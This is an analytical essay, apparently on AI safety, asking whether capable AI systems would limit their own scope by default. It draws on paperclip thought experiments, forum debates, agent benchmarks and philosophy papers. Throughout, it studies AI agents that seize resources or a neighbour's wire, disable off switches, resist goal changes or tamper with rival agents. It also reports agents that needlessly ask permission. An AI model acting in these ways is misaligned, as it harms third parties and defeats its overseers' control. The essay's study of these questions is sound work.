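# Whether capable AI systems would restrict their own scope by default

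## What would it mean for an AI system to restrict its own scope?

An AI system restricts its own scope when it stays within the bounds of its task even though nothing external forces it to. Scope here covers what the task leaves open: how much the system may produce, how many resources it may use, what kinds of action it may take, how long it may continue, and whether it may make itself more capable. The question hardly arises for a pocket calculator, which can do nothing except its task, but it becomes serious for systems that plan over many steps, operate other software and might one day help build their successors. Some writers expect such systems to stay within sensible bounds by default, while others see no reason to expect this.

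The dispute grew out of older arguments about machines that improve themselves. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, recounts I. J. Good's argument that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any human at all such activities would design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good added that the first such machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Decades later the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligent system given the trivial job of making as many paperclips as possible. The system works out that it can make more by turning the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory.

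The obvious reply to the worry that an AI system would make too many paperclips is to order fewer. Suppose a small firm tells a capable AI system to make ten, and gives it a bank card, a web browser and control of a wire-bending machine.

### Four limits in an order for ten paperclips

The only number in the order limits how many paperclips the system makes. It doesn't limit the wire, electricity or money used to make them, so a system could make exactly ten paperclips and empty the firm's account doing so. The first kind of limit, on how much the system does, therefore covers every quantity that matters to the people who gave the order, including inputs as well as products.

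A frugal system might still do something wrong. For example, it could get the wire for ten paperclips without spending anything by breaking into a neighbouring workshop's ordering system and redirecting a delivery, which would be a crime. Limiting how much a system does or spends therefore does not determine which actions it takes.

Restricting scope also means stopping when the task is done. A system asked to make ten paperclips might shut down after the tenth, or it might keep checking the tray through a camera every hour for the rest of the year, using almost no resources and only permitted means.

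Before bending any wire, the system could also rewrite its own planning software, or train a better successor and hand the job over to it. It might do this cheaply, lawfully and well before noon. Self-improvement is listed separately because it changes the system that was supposed to observe the other three limits. If a system keeps to its budget today, that does not guarantee that its successor will.

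These four headings are close to the ones OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, arrived at for practical reasons. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, requires an assistant doing multi-step work to operate within a "scope of autonomy" that it shares with the user. OpenAI suggests recording that scope in a form with fields for maximum cost, allowed tools and latest time. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, after which the assistant stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. The assistant may not modify itself, acquire resources or start subordinate agents unless the instructions explicitly authorise it. It must keep to the scope even when stepping outside it looks better for the user. If it cannot do the job within the scope, it should report that and ask.

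### Agents, goals and maximisers

An agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing actions, observing the results and choosing again. Its final goal is what it pursues for its own sake. In the paperclip case, having ten paperclips might be the final goal, while buying wire is only a means. Bostrom and others argue that very different final goals give reasons for the same means, such as gaining resources, which is called instrumental convergence. Goal specification is the process of setting what a system pursues, through code, training or instruction, and the resulting goal can differ from what the designers intended. Capability is how well a system achieves whatever goal it has, across many tasks. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

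Much of the older literature treats a capable agent as a maximiser, an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score on its goal. The expected score of an action *a* is the sum, over every possible outcome *o*, of the chance of that outcome given the action times the score of the outcome:

E(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*)

Suppose the score U is 1 if ten paperclips exist at noon and 0 otherwise. Bending wire on the firm's own machine has a 0.95 chance of success. Also commandeering the neighbour's machine as a spare raises the chance to 0.97. If these are the only two options, a maximiser takes the second, because it is more likely to succeed and the score contains no term for neighbours.

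It is an open question whether real systems work like this. Burden points out that reinforcement learning, a common training method, typically teaches a system to maximise expected reward, but that humans do not obviously maximise anything. If they don't, human-level general intelligence does not require maximising, and an argument that holds for maximisers may fail for a capable system with a different design.

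Self-improvement means a system making itself more capable or building a more capable successor. This deliberately broad definition covers both a program that edits its own code and an AI system that researches how to train the next model.

The systems at issue in 2025 and 2026 are mostly language models, which developers turn into agents in stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, developers begin with pre-training, in which they run a neural network through billions or trillions of examples, mainly text for a language model, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections whenever it makes mistakes. This produces a base model with broad knowledge and no particular job. In post-training, developers refine the model on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs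 and penalises undesirable ones. The rewards may be based on human preferences, or on automatic checks where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics and programming. Finally, developers add software called scaffolding, which gives the model tools such as a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and the model plans a step, uses a tool, reads the result and plans the next step.

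No programmer writes down a final goal at any stage of this process in the way the formula above assumes. The firm's order for paperclips is only the last thing that specifies the model's goal, after training has already shaped what the model is inclined to do. A limit on scope that the order leaves out may therefore have been learned in training, or it may be missing altogether.

### Limits from outside and limits the system keeps

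The firm could impose the limits itself. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a typical barrier, called a sandbox, for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The user lists the files and network addresses that the agent's commands may access, and the operating system enforces the list for every command and any process a command starts. Permission prompts also limit the agent, but they are slower because it has to wait for a person to approve an action. If the paperclip system tries to reach the neighbour's ordering system and the operating system refuses the connection, the limit has held, but nobody has learned whether the system would restrain itself.

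In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) distinguishes technical permission, which means that the platform will not stop an action, from delegation, which means that someone assigned the work. Software enforces permission, while delegation depends on review and custom. An agent's instructions usually assign it only some of the actions that the platform permits, and any restraint from taking the others has to come from the agent. Kanchi counts an action as a violation if the platform permits it, the delegation does not cover it, and it changes something belonging to another party. The same gap exists in human workplaces, where an engineer may have the access needed to restart another team's service but would still commit a breach by doing so unasked.

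Kanchi argues that organisations cannot close this gap by tightening permissions, because assignments change by the hour and nobody reissues access rights for each new ticket. That seems right for large shared systems. It is less compelling for a single agent on a single job, where a sandbox can permit little more than the task requires, and Kanchi excludes agents tightly sandboxed for each task. For the same reason, Kanchi's test environment logs out-of-scope actions but lets them succeed, since blocking them would test the access controls rather than whether the agent restricts itself.

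An unenforced limit may be just a sentence. *ScopeBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents, presents each task in three versions, with no statement of scope, a casual one or a formal one. Actions that are permitted in the first version are violations in the other two. An agent can complete the scoped versions only by breaking the stated scope, so any agent that completes one must have broken the limit. Failure is weak evidence of restraint, because the agent may have held back or may have tried and lacked the skill. A system restricts itself only if it could have gone further, which is one reason the good behaviour of weak systems is poor evidence about strong ones.

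People often leave the limits of a task unstated. An order for ten paperclips does not say to leave the neighbours alone, because any person would find that too obvious to mention. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a measurement problem, since an agent whose prompt states the authorised scope can check its actions against the text instead of inferring a boundary. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives everyday examples of unwritten boundaries. Its scripted agent, while planning a trip, calls the airport without being asked to and reads the user's bank activity to help with the budget. Both actions look useful, but the user authorised neither. A system could do well with written limits and badly with unwritten ones, or the reverse.

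A system can also hold back too much. A paperclip system that asks the firm for permission before every bend in the wire stays well inside its scope but is close to useless. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of the failures that users report, lists 498 cases of agents acting outside the intended task (7.5% of the total) and 276 of agents taking consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking. It also lists 81 cases of agents asking for permission when they should have gone ahead. Because users chose what to report, these counts are weak evidence of how often agents fail in each direction, but they do show that both failures occur.

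An agent can also do harm while staying within its scope. In one of Kanchi's simulations, two agents each handle a security incident and compete for a shared slot. An agent can delay its rival by tampering with the rival's incident, which breaks the delegation. It can cause the same delay by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, which is within its authority. Only the tampering is a failure of self-restriction as defined here.

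### Three readings of "by default"

A system restricts itself by default if it does so without work aimed specifically at producing that behaviour. People who say "by default" may still mean quite different things.

The boldest claim is that any sufficiently capable agent would restrict its scope, whoever built it and whatever its final goal. A single highly capable agent that clearly ignores its limits would refute this, but no number of well-behaved products could prove it, because they might all behave well due to some design feature that other capable agents lack.

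A more modest claim is that developers trying to make a usable product would end up with a restrained system as a matter of course, because people would not buy a paperclip machine that empties their bank accounts. On this view, a careless or malicious builder could still produce an unrestrained system. Evidence for the claim would have to come from how development actually goes, particularly from whether systems stay restrained in respects that nobody paid special attention to.

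The narrowest claim is that current training happens to produce restraint. Experiments on current models can test this claim directly, and it could be true even if the other two are false. It could also be false while the boldest claim is true, if today's models are not yet capable enough for the boldest claim to apply to them. The boldest claim would guarantee restraint only above some level of capability, so a defender who never says what that level is can dismiss any counterexample as coming from a model below it.

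One of Kanchi's results illustrates why support for one reading is weak support for another. When the task and permissions stayed the same and an out-of-scope action was profitable, models of an earlier generation took it in about nine episodes out of ten. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, took it in none of 100. The newer models are more capable and were also trained differently, so the result fits the claim about agents in general and the claim about current methods equally well. The models that declined mostly cited the harm to the other agent rather than the limits of their own assignment, so the result may not hold where overstepping hurts nobody.

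If a developer trained its models specifically to respect assignments, the result would not be evidence of default behaviour on any reading of "default". This problem affects most evidence from commercial models. OpenAI trains its models on versions of the *Model Spec*, including its scope rules, so when one of those models stops at its budget, the most likely explanation may be that OpenAI trained it to stop.

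People who expect AI systems to restrain themselves by default argue that a system able to improve itself must understand its task, its makers and its own risks so well that it would keep its actions within sensible bounds without being told to. Opponents reply that capability and goals are separable, so a system could understand exactly where its makers wanted it to stop and still continue.

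## Why might a system able to improve itself also limit itself?

One of the fullest early arguments that AI systems would stay within bounds came out of a dispute over whether building a generally intelligent machine would probably kill everyone. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, Ben Goertzel (2010) objected to the view that it would, which was common around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Goertzel was himself trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can learn whatever a person can, and the institute had helped to fund his project, OpenCog, in 2008. By 2010, readers of his blog were telling him they hoped OpenCog would fail, because they thought creating an AGI without a proof of its safety amounted to killing everyone.

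Goertzel phrased the "Scary Idea" as the claim that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He could find no clear argument for it in print, so he put one together from four claims he kept hearing. First, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. Second, human values are complex and fragile, so a system with a rough copy of them would soon drift from them. Third, an AGI above a certain level would be fairly likely to go through a "hard takeoff", improving itself repeatedly until nobody could stop it. Fourth, a hard takeoff that didn't start from a provably friendly design would very probably produce a system with no respect for people's right to exist.

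Goertzel found the first claim reasonably plausible but agreed much less with the others. Human values have changed throughout history, and they seemed robust to him. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely until a system had clearly matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He had no strong sense of how such a takeoff would turn out. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe, since nobody knows how to define safety as a mathematically precise goal. He wanted researchers to build early systems such as artificial toddlers, study how they behave, and use that evidence to decide what to do next.

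None of this implies that an AGI would limit itself. In a later comment that other participants treated as his, Goertzel strongly suspected that an AGI as capable as a smart computer scientist would go through a hard takeoff unless its makers had given it goals that worked against one. He was therefore treating restraint as something the makers would have to build in.

The argument for self-restriction came from one of his readers. On 1 November 2010 Alexander Kruel, who wrote on the forum LessWrong as XiXiDu, posted *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (Kruel 2010). He asked the institute to set out its reasoning with explicit probabilities, so that outsiders could substitute their own. One uncertainty he wanted it to address was the chance of unfriendly AI compared with friendly or "abulic" AI. Abulia is an impaired ability to make decisions or act independently, so an abulic machine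 would be harmless because it would do very little. Much of the long thread under the post is about whether that outcome is likely.

### Kruel's argument

Kruel made his case in scattered replies and never set it out in order. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A system can improve itself only if it has a measure of success, because otherwise it cannot tell an improvement from any other change.
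2. A measure of success requires an exact specification of the output.
3. Makers who can specify a paperclip exactly can also specify ten of them, and can set bounds on the space, time and resources used.
4. A machine has no urge of its own to go beyond what its makers told it to do.
5. Unbounded action would therefore require makers who succeed at general intelligence, planning and self-improvement but fail at the limit. Such a selective failure is unlikely.

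To support premise 2, he pointed out that a system making plastic paperclips could not know that extreme heat was bad for them unless it knew what a paperclip was. For premise 5, he argued that a research team is much more likely to build a mediocre chess program than one that beats every human and then oversteps some limit its makers forgot to set. He expected most AGI projects to end the same way, with machines that failed, sat idle or stopped. He didn't deny that the risk was considerable, but he disputed the claim that nearly every path leads to disaster.

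Kruel also believed that getting a machine to improve itself was really hard, but that limiting its self-improvement would then be very easy. His critics supposed the opposite. If Kruel was right, any team that could build a self-improving machine would have little trouble limiting it.

The premises give two separate reasons to expect restraint. In premises 1 to 3, the makers include the limits when they specify the task. In premise 4, nobody needs to include them because the machine has no motive to go further. Kruel relied on both reasons, and at one point wrote that makers would not have to make the constraints clear. If the claim is about capable agents in general, it depends mostly on premise 4, because only that premise would lead to restraint without anyone working on it.

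### Does a measure of success bring limits with it?

Premise 1 is hard to dispute if "measure" is taken loosely, but premise 2 is too strong. Commenters replied that a general intelligence told to make paperclips would start by finding out what they were if it didn't know. Training on human preferences makes the premise look even weaker, because a measure only has to rank results to guide improvement, and a person can prefer one answer to another without being able to specify a good answer exactly.

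A ranking of outcomes may have no best outcome. One commenter observed that "maximise the number of paperclips in the universe" would be a very simple goal to implement, whereas nobody knew how to properly describe the goal of helping humanity without doing anything bad along the way. The paperclip goal satisfies premises 1 and 2 because it determines exactly which of two outcomes is better, but it contains no limit. Specifying the product in more detail, such as giving the wire gauge to a hundredth of a millimetre, wouldn't add one.

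Premise 3 is sound but limited. Someone who can tell a system to make paperclips can also tell it to make only ten, and one of Kruel's critics conceded that this sort of limit was unlikely to be the problem. The critic thought the difficulty was getting every other part of the specification right and keeping it right while the system changed itself.

Kruel's example of a racing driver shows what the other parts might be. He imagined an AGI told to become faster than any human in Formula 1, and asked how it could learn the sport without noticing that it has rules, and why it would keep improving once it had beaten everyone. A commenter answered that it might obey the rules of the race and still win, because it could raise money on the financial markets, buy the other teams and sack their good drivers. Makers can write down only the limits they think of, and how hard it is to write a complete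 set is a large, separate question.

Measures of success that are easy to collect also tend to leave out how the system achieved its results. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will ...*, a LessWrong post, is mostly sceptical that useful AI must be dangerous, but it concedes that for many jobs trainers can judge the state of the world more easily than the validity of actions. A trading firm sees its profit every day, while the justice system takes far longer to establish that a trade was improper. If the firm trained a system on daily profit, it would measure success well but place almost no limits on the system's methods.

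### Would makers get everything right except the limit?

The most persistent reply to Kruel came from a commenter called pjeby, who argued that programmers are routinely wrong when they believe they have told a computer exactly what they want. In an often-told story, researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs, but it learned to recognise the time of day the photographs were taken. In pjeby's view, giving a finished AI system an instruction is still programming, so people will make the same kind of mistake.

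Kruel answered that faulty software usually fails to do its job, so programmers careless enough to botch the limit should botch the self-improvement long before that. Another commenter in the thread disagreed, saying that programs often do their job while using too many resources, demanding too many permissions or causing unwanted side effects. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it, are a major cause of security failures, yet they remain in products because the products work well enough to sell.

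This is a good reply to premise 5. A firm testing its paperclip machine will notice if no paperclips come out, and will fix the problem. It may not notice that the machine would take a neighbour's wire during a shortage, because no shortage occurred in the test. Testing removes the failures that stop a product from working but leaves many others, so ordinary development tends to produce the selective failure that Kruel thought improbable.

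Kruel's sense of the odds also depends on whether he counts every attempt or only the machines that work. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 teams try to build a self-improving AGI. Ten succeed, and five of those ten leave a serious gap in the limits. Only one team in 200 has built a dangerous machine, as Kruel would expect. But half the machines that work are dangerous, and the 990 teams that failed can try again. One commenter made the same point without numbers, saying that success was less likely because most researchers were working on narrower systems, but that this didn't affect what would happen if someone succeeded.

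Kruel had a better answer, which he mentioned but didn't develop. He believed that the insight needed to build a self-improving system would also allow its makers to constrain what it did. If the two skills go together, the teams that succeed are the ones most likely to get the limits right. A critic replied that a team could plausibly build a strong AGI without any idea how to define a friendly goal. Neither offered evidence. Whether the skills go together probably depends on the limit. Understanding how a planner works should help a team cap its running time, but would help much less with deciding which of its plans a neighbour would object to.

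The argument pjeby made also has a weakness. He challenged Kruel to name one person whose programs never do anything unexpected, and nobody can. But most unexpected behaviour is a crash or a wrong number in a report, so routine error makes some overstepping very likely without showing that it would be catastrophic. A more careful critic accepted that makers could define a goal with limits in it, but worried about an accidental loophole. This critic thought nobody in 2010 could honestly claim more than 95 to 99% confidence that such a goal system would work properly, and that a remaining 1 to 5% chance of extinction was far too high. Kruel could accept all of this and still say that disaster was not the likely outcome.

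In some of pjeby's examples, a machine misreads its instructions. One is told to make people happy and fixes their faces into permanent smiles. Kruel found it absurd that a machine clever enough to do this would not know what people meant. Richard Loosemore later developed this objection further.

### Does a machine need an urge to overstep?

Premise 4 drew the most exasperated replies. Several commenters told Kruel that nobody has to tell a system to improve itself, because being more capable helps with nearly any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. A program set to win chess games, manage traffic or find a cure for cancer might discover that hijacking other people's computers would give it more processing power. It might also work out that being switched off would delay the cure, and treat the off switch as a fault to repair. Commenters referred Kruel to the standard source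 on the idea, Omohundro (2008). *The Basic AI Drives* argued that attempts to stop a system from improving itself by outside constraints would end in an arms race of measures and countermeasures. It granted that makers could easily give a system an aversion to one specific kind of self-improvement, such as changing its own machine code, but the system would still have a reason to make other changes that improved its prospects.

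Kruel replied that such routes are not naturally rational. Someone who wants to lose weight does not consider emigrating to a place where food is scarce, although it would work. This comparison supports his argument less than it seems to, because people reject the plan for the sake of other things they care about, such as their families, their jobs and having enough to eat. A machine whose only goal was to reduce weight would have no such reason to reject it.

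Kruel had also asked why people assume that a machine must be made to care about not harming humans but needn't be made to care about improving itself. A fair answer in the thread is that a machine directed at making paperclips already has a reason to do whatever helps to make them. That includes taking the neighbour's wire, unless something in its goals counts against taking it. Premise 4 could therefore be true, in the sense that the machine doesn't seek excess for its own sake, and the machine could still exceed its scope.

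A limited goal limits how much a system has reason to produce, but it doesn't limit the system's actions or self-improvement in the same way. A system whose only goal is to make exactly ten paperclips has no reason to make an eleventh, but it could have reason to take more actions or improve itself if doing so helps it make the ten.

The strength of the instrumental argument depends on whether a system reasons from its goal to whatever means would serve it. *Self-improvement executors are not goal maximizers*, a later forum post close to Kruel's position, argues that systems don't do this automatically. According to the post, agents carry out the particular habits they have acquired, so a designer has to specify the habits that produce self-improvement. A designer who wants some goal G achieved can build a system to achieve it, a second system that builds the first, or a third that builds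 the second. On this view, the designer can't just tell the third system to do G and leave it to work out the rest, as some people expect. This view fits a program with a fixed set of moves better than it fits today's language-model agents, which plan some steps that nobody listed in advance.

Goertzel gave a simpler reason for doubting that early systems would improve themselves dramatically. He thought they would not be smart enough. A critic objected that a machine might match a toddler by some measures and far exceed adults by others, including the ability to read and improve code. Any lack of skill would also disappear as the systems got better. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* questions whether even a skilled system would gain by improving itself, arguing that the incentives are more complicated than the classic accounts allow.

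### A task that ends and a goal that never does

One commenter in the thread suggested that the two sides were picturing different machines. Kruel seemed to imagine an AI that receives a task, perhaps with constraints, completes it and then reports that it has finished. His critics imagined an AI whose purpose is to keep maximising a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, with any constraints included as penalties. This explains much of the disagreement, because each side could be right about the machine it had in mind.

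Kruel asked why makers who could explain paperclips to an AI could not tell it to produce ten. His critic responded with the example of a machine told to make ten paperclips per day as efficiently as possible, and predicted that it would quite probably wipe out humanity. When Kruel asked why, the critic's explanation began with the words "per day" and went on to cite interrupted supplies, the collapse of civilisation and the limited lifespan of the sun. None of these would affect a machine that had to finish by noon, but the critic had changed Kruel's one-off task into one with no end date.

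A little arithmetic shows how much the two words change. Suppose a paperclip machine runs each day with probability *p*, and that after the first interruption it never runs again. If its task is a single day's batch, its expected score is simply *p*. If it scores one point for every day on which it delivers, for ever, its expected score is

*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + ... = *p* / (1 − *p*)

If the machine finds a way to cut the daily chance of interruption from 1% to 0.1%, perhaps by disabling its off switch, its score for the single batch rises from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of less than 1%. Its score for the standing goal rises from 99 to 999, about a tenfold gain, and the next such improvement would raise it roughly tenfold again. A strict maximiser would still take the tiny gain on the single batch if doing so had no drawback, so giving a goal an end does not by itself guarantee modest behaviour.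 However, quite a small drawback or penalty would be enough to outweigh that gain.

As a remedy for the standing kind, the commenter who had noticed the two pictures proposed building in diminishing returns and rising costs to scale over the short term, which would steer the machine away from explosive growth. Someone replied that it would still try to grow quickly, to protect its future score against deactivation. Kruel objected that this assumed something like fear, but a planner only needs to predict that a machine that is off makes no paperclips, much as a chess program guards its king without being afraid for it. The prediction matters only if the machine has something left to do. A machine that has delivered its ten paperclips loses nothing by being switched off, provided its goal ended with the delivery and did not include, say, making sure the paperclips continued to exist.

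Another critic disputed the word "efficiently", arguing that a machine that measured efficiency in energy per paperclip could hardly destroy humanity using a few hundred kilojoules a day. The critic suggested ordering ten paperclips, made with ten kilojoules in total, and telling the machine not to worry too much about failing. A machine following that order would be a satisficer, an agent that accepts any action whose expected score passes a set threshold. The critic thought such machines were relatively safe.

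Kruel's critics had mostly assumed that an AGI would have a standing utility function. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* treats this as a hypothesis that could be false, and separates two versions of it. The first is that the first AGI will behave as if it were maximising some utility function. The second is that systems will increasingly behave this way as they pass well beyond human level. If only the second version is true, Kruel could be right about early systems and wrong about later ones. *AI agents have contextual utility functions* defends a view closer to Kruel's, arguing that what an agent values depends on its context or on the time, and that developers would struggle to train a system obsessed with one thing.

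Kruel eventually attributed the disagreement to definitions. He had used "general intelligence" to mean the potential to learn whatever a human can learn, with no goal built in. His critics meant a system that already had goals, planning and foresight, and he conceded that his argument was not compelling for such a system. This concession matters more than he suggested, because developers now build agents that plan towards goals. His argument still has some support, because users usually ask for tasks that have an end. An agent that has booked the flight or fixed the bug has nothing left to do under that request, unless training has also given it an aim that outlasts the task.

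## Would a modest goal lead to modest actions?

Kruel's order for ten paperclips has an obvious end, but a system filling it may never be completely certain that it has finished. A camera might have miscounted the clips, or one of them might be cracked. Several writers have argued that this small doubt could lead a system with a very limited goal to do far more than anyone wanted, because money, computing power and its own survival would all help it become more certain.

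### Why different goals call for the same means

The argument rests on instrumental convergence. Omohundro had expected capable systems to improve and protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged and gather resources. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom made a similar list and turned the idea into a general thesis. He called something a convergent instrumental value if having it would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such things.

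The list includes keeping a goal unchanged. If the makers of a paperclip machine changed its goal from making paperclips to destroying them, there would probably be fewer paperclips, so its current goal gives it a reason to resist the change.

An AI's goal doesn't have to be ambitious for its actions to be extreme. The forum encyclopaedia entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* gives the example of an AI that has to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. One proof would achieve the goal, but the AI might convert all the matter it could reach into computer processors to find it. This goal is finite but very hard, so most of the damage would come before the AI succeeded. Making ten paperclips is easy, so any damage would have to come from what the system does afterwards.

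In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to make a fixed number of paperclips. A sensible reasoner is never certain of a fact about the physical world, so after making the last paperclip, the AI still assigns a small probability to having failed. It can reduce that probability by recounting, inspecting the clips or building better instruments. If nothing else matters to it, it has a reason to keep doing so forever.

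### The machine that keeps recounting

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the goal scores 1 if ten sound paperclips exist and 0 otherwise, and that the system is 99% sure they do. Each recount catches half of the remaining possible errors, and the system repairs whatever it finds, so its doubt halves every time. The expected score after *k* recounts is 1 − 0.01 × 2^(−*k*), and the *k*-th recount adds

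0.01 × 2^(−*k*)

This is 0.005 for the first recount and 0.0025 for the second. It soon becomes tiny but never reaches zero, so a maximiser that loses nothing by recounting never stops.

Now suppose that each recount takes 0.0001 off the score.

| Recount | Gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005000 | 0.004900 |
| 2 | 0.002500 | 0.002400 |
| 3 | 0.001250 | 0.001150 |
| 4 | 0.000625 | 0.000525 |
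| 5 | 0.000313 | 0.000213 |
| 6 | 0.000156 | 0.000056 |
| 7 | 0.000078 | −0.000022 |

The system stops after six recounts because the penalty for a seventh would outweigh the benefit. The exact size of the penalty makes little difference. If it were a tenth as large, at 0.00001 per recount, the system would stop after nine.

The system would recount forever only if three assumptions hold. First, it has to be a maximiser, since a satisficer content with a 95% chance of success would not recount even once. Second, its score must not penalise the use of time, electricity or anything else that recounting uses up. The firm's electricity bill matters only if it lowers the system's score. Third, the system must always have another action available, which it would not if somebody unplugged the machine. Designers can try to change any of these conditions, but how well that works is a separate problem.

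The example also makes recounting look more harmless than it might be, because it assumes that each new count catches half the errors the earlier ones missed. In practice, a camera that cannot detect a hairline crack will miss it every time, so recounting with the same camera soon stops helping. A maximiser would then have a reason to try something different, such as buying a better camera or taking one from the neighbouring workshop. Endless recounting only wastes electricity, but the same small doubt could also give the system a reason to take actions nobody had authorised.

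### What would an agent with unknown goals do?

Bostrom's inference from "useful for many goals" to "likely to be pursued" has drawn the most criticism. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) separates the claim that having power, technology or resources would be valuable to an agent from the claim that pursuing them would be rational. Only the second claim predicts what an agent will do. Gallow gives himself as an example. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail.

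*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar distinction, between what it calls Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. It adds that agents have several goals and are not always willing to sacrifice the others for one. This is a good point about people, and perhaps about language models, which learn many inclinations in training. It does not apply to a machine with only one goal, such as the recounting machine.

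Some people told Gallow that a superintelligent agent would pursue these means anyway because they would cost it so little. He answered that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires. Anyone who thinks an intelligent agent could have any desires whatsoever has no basis for that assumption.

To test the claim about pursuit, Gallow imagined an agent whose desires nobody knows. He gave every possible way the world could turn out a random score for how well it would satisfy the agent. The scores are independent of one another and have the same average, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as the same distance below it. The description of a world includes what the agent did, so the agent can care about its own actions as well as their results. Gallow then asked which act would have the highest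 expected score.

In a single choice between two acts, an agent like this is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the acts are. For example, it is as likely to prefer leaving the neighbour's wire alone as taking it. With three or more acts, the agent is slightly more likely to choose those that leave less to chance, provided the random scores it gives to worlds follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each possible outcome, adding the squares and taking the square root. An act with a certain outcome gets 1, one that depends on a fair coin gets about 0.71, and one with four equally likely outcomes gets 0.5. When this value is high, the agent's rating of the act depends almost entirely on the random score of one world, so the act is more often the best option and also more often the worst.

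Gallow's agent would be a little less likely to choose actions that leave more to chance, and this does not favour the means on Bostrom's list. Self-improvement, for example, seems to leave more to chance, because an agent that improves its own thinking cannot easily predict what it will choose afterwards.

Choices made in sequence produce another bias, towards keeping options open. In Gallow's example, an agent with random desires is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. If there are ten prizes and it must take the tenth if it gets that far, the first prize has only a one in ten chance of being the one it likes best, so nine times in ten it will wait. Gallow shows that this bias, which seems to favour staying alive, can also favour risking death. Suppose the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it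 survives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more later choices, so the agent will probably play.

The third bias is towards keeping its present desires, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

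Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false. When a commenter on a draft asked about plans to seek power, Gallow replied that two of the biases he describes conflict with each other. There are more such plans, because they lead to more choices, but they are also less predictable, and he had no idea which effect would be stronger.

His result is only partly reassuring. He shows that random desires do not bias an agent towards most of the things on Bostrom's list, but an even chance of theft in a choice between two acts would still alarm the neighbour. He also proves that when *n* acts are available, each has at least a 1 in 2^(*n*−1) chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. A real agent has so many acts available that this minimum is negligible.

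His agent also differs from the paperclip machine because the firm knows roughly what it ordered. Gallow accepts that an AI trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to want something random, but he sets the point aside for the sake of argument. When the goal is known, its consequences can be worked out directly, as he does for an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would delay the milk, so it does neither. Because the milk must arrive "as soon as possible", every extra step counts against the agent's goal, unlike in the case of the machine that recounts endlessly.

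Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. The recounting argument relies on this account, since the hundredth recount raises the goal's probability by only an extremely small amount. Someone who thinks that promoting a goal takes more than this can deny that the machine has any reason to do the hundredth recount, though a strict maximiser of expected score would still do it.

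### How much would power be worth to a paperclip machine?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the older view. He also starts with an agent whose goals are unknown and assumes that it maximises its expected score, which he notes is a substantive assumption. The agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome, and only final outcomes have scores. He assumes less than Gallow about how the scores are drawn. The draw must not favour any outcome over another, must not rule out any combination of scores, and must make it practically certain that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

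Tarsney measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can bring about. If one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. It is practically certain to do so if that position extends its reach in every direction, as a large sum of money might. These results are close to obvious, and Gallow had warned that convergence becomes true but uninteresting if "power" just means an ability to get what one wants without giving anything up. Tarsney answers that his results also apply when gaining power requires a sacrifice, because an agent that is sure to prefer the stronger position will accept some risk to reach it, if the risk is small enough.

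His account also explains the recounting. An agent can always ignore free information and act as it would have done anyway. I. J. Good proved a related theorem that free information never has negative value for a maximiser of expected score. A recount that takes no time or resources is free information, but Tarsney points out that information in real life is almost never literally free.

Tarsney and Gallow disagree less than their titles suggest. In Gallow's model, each outcome includes the act that led to it, so no act can offer everything another offers. Tarsney scores only final outcomes, so one act can offer everything another does. He also considers agents that might dislike seeking power in itself. Power-seeking would then no longer be certain, but he suspects that a random agent would still lean towards power, since it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it.

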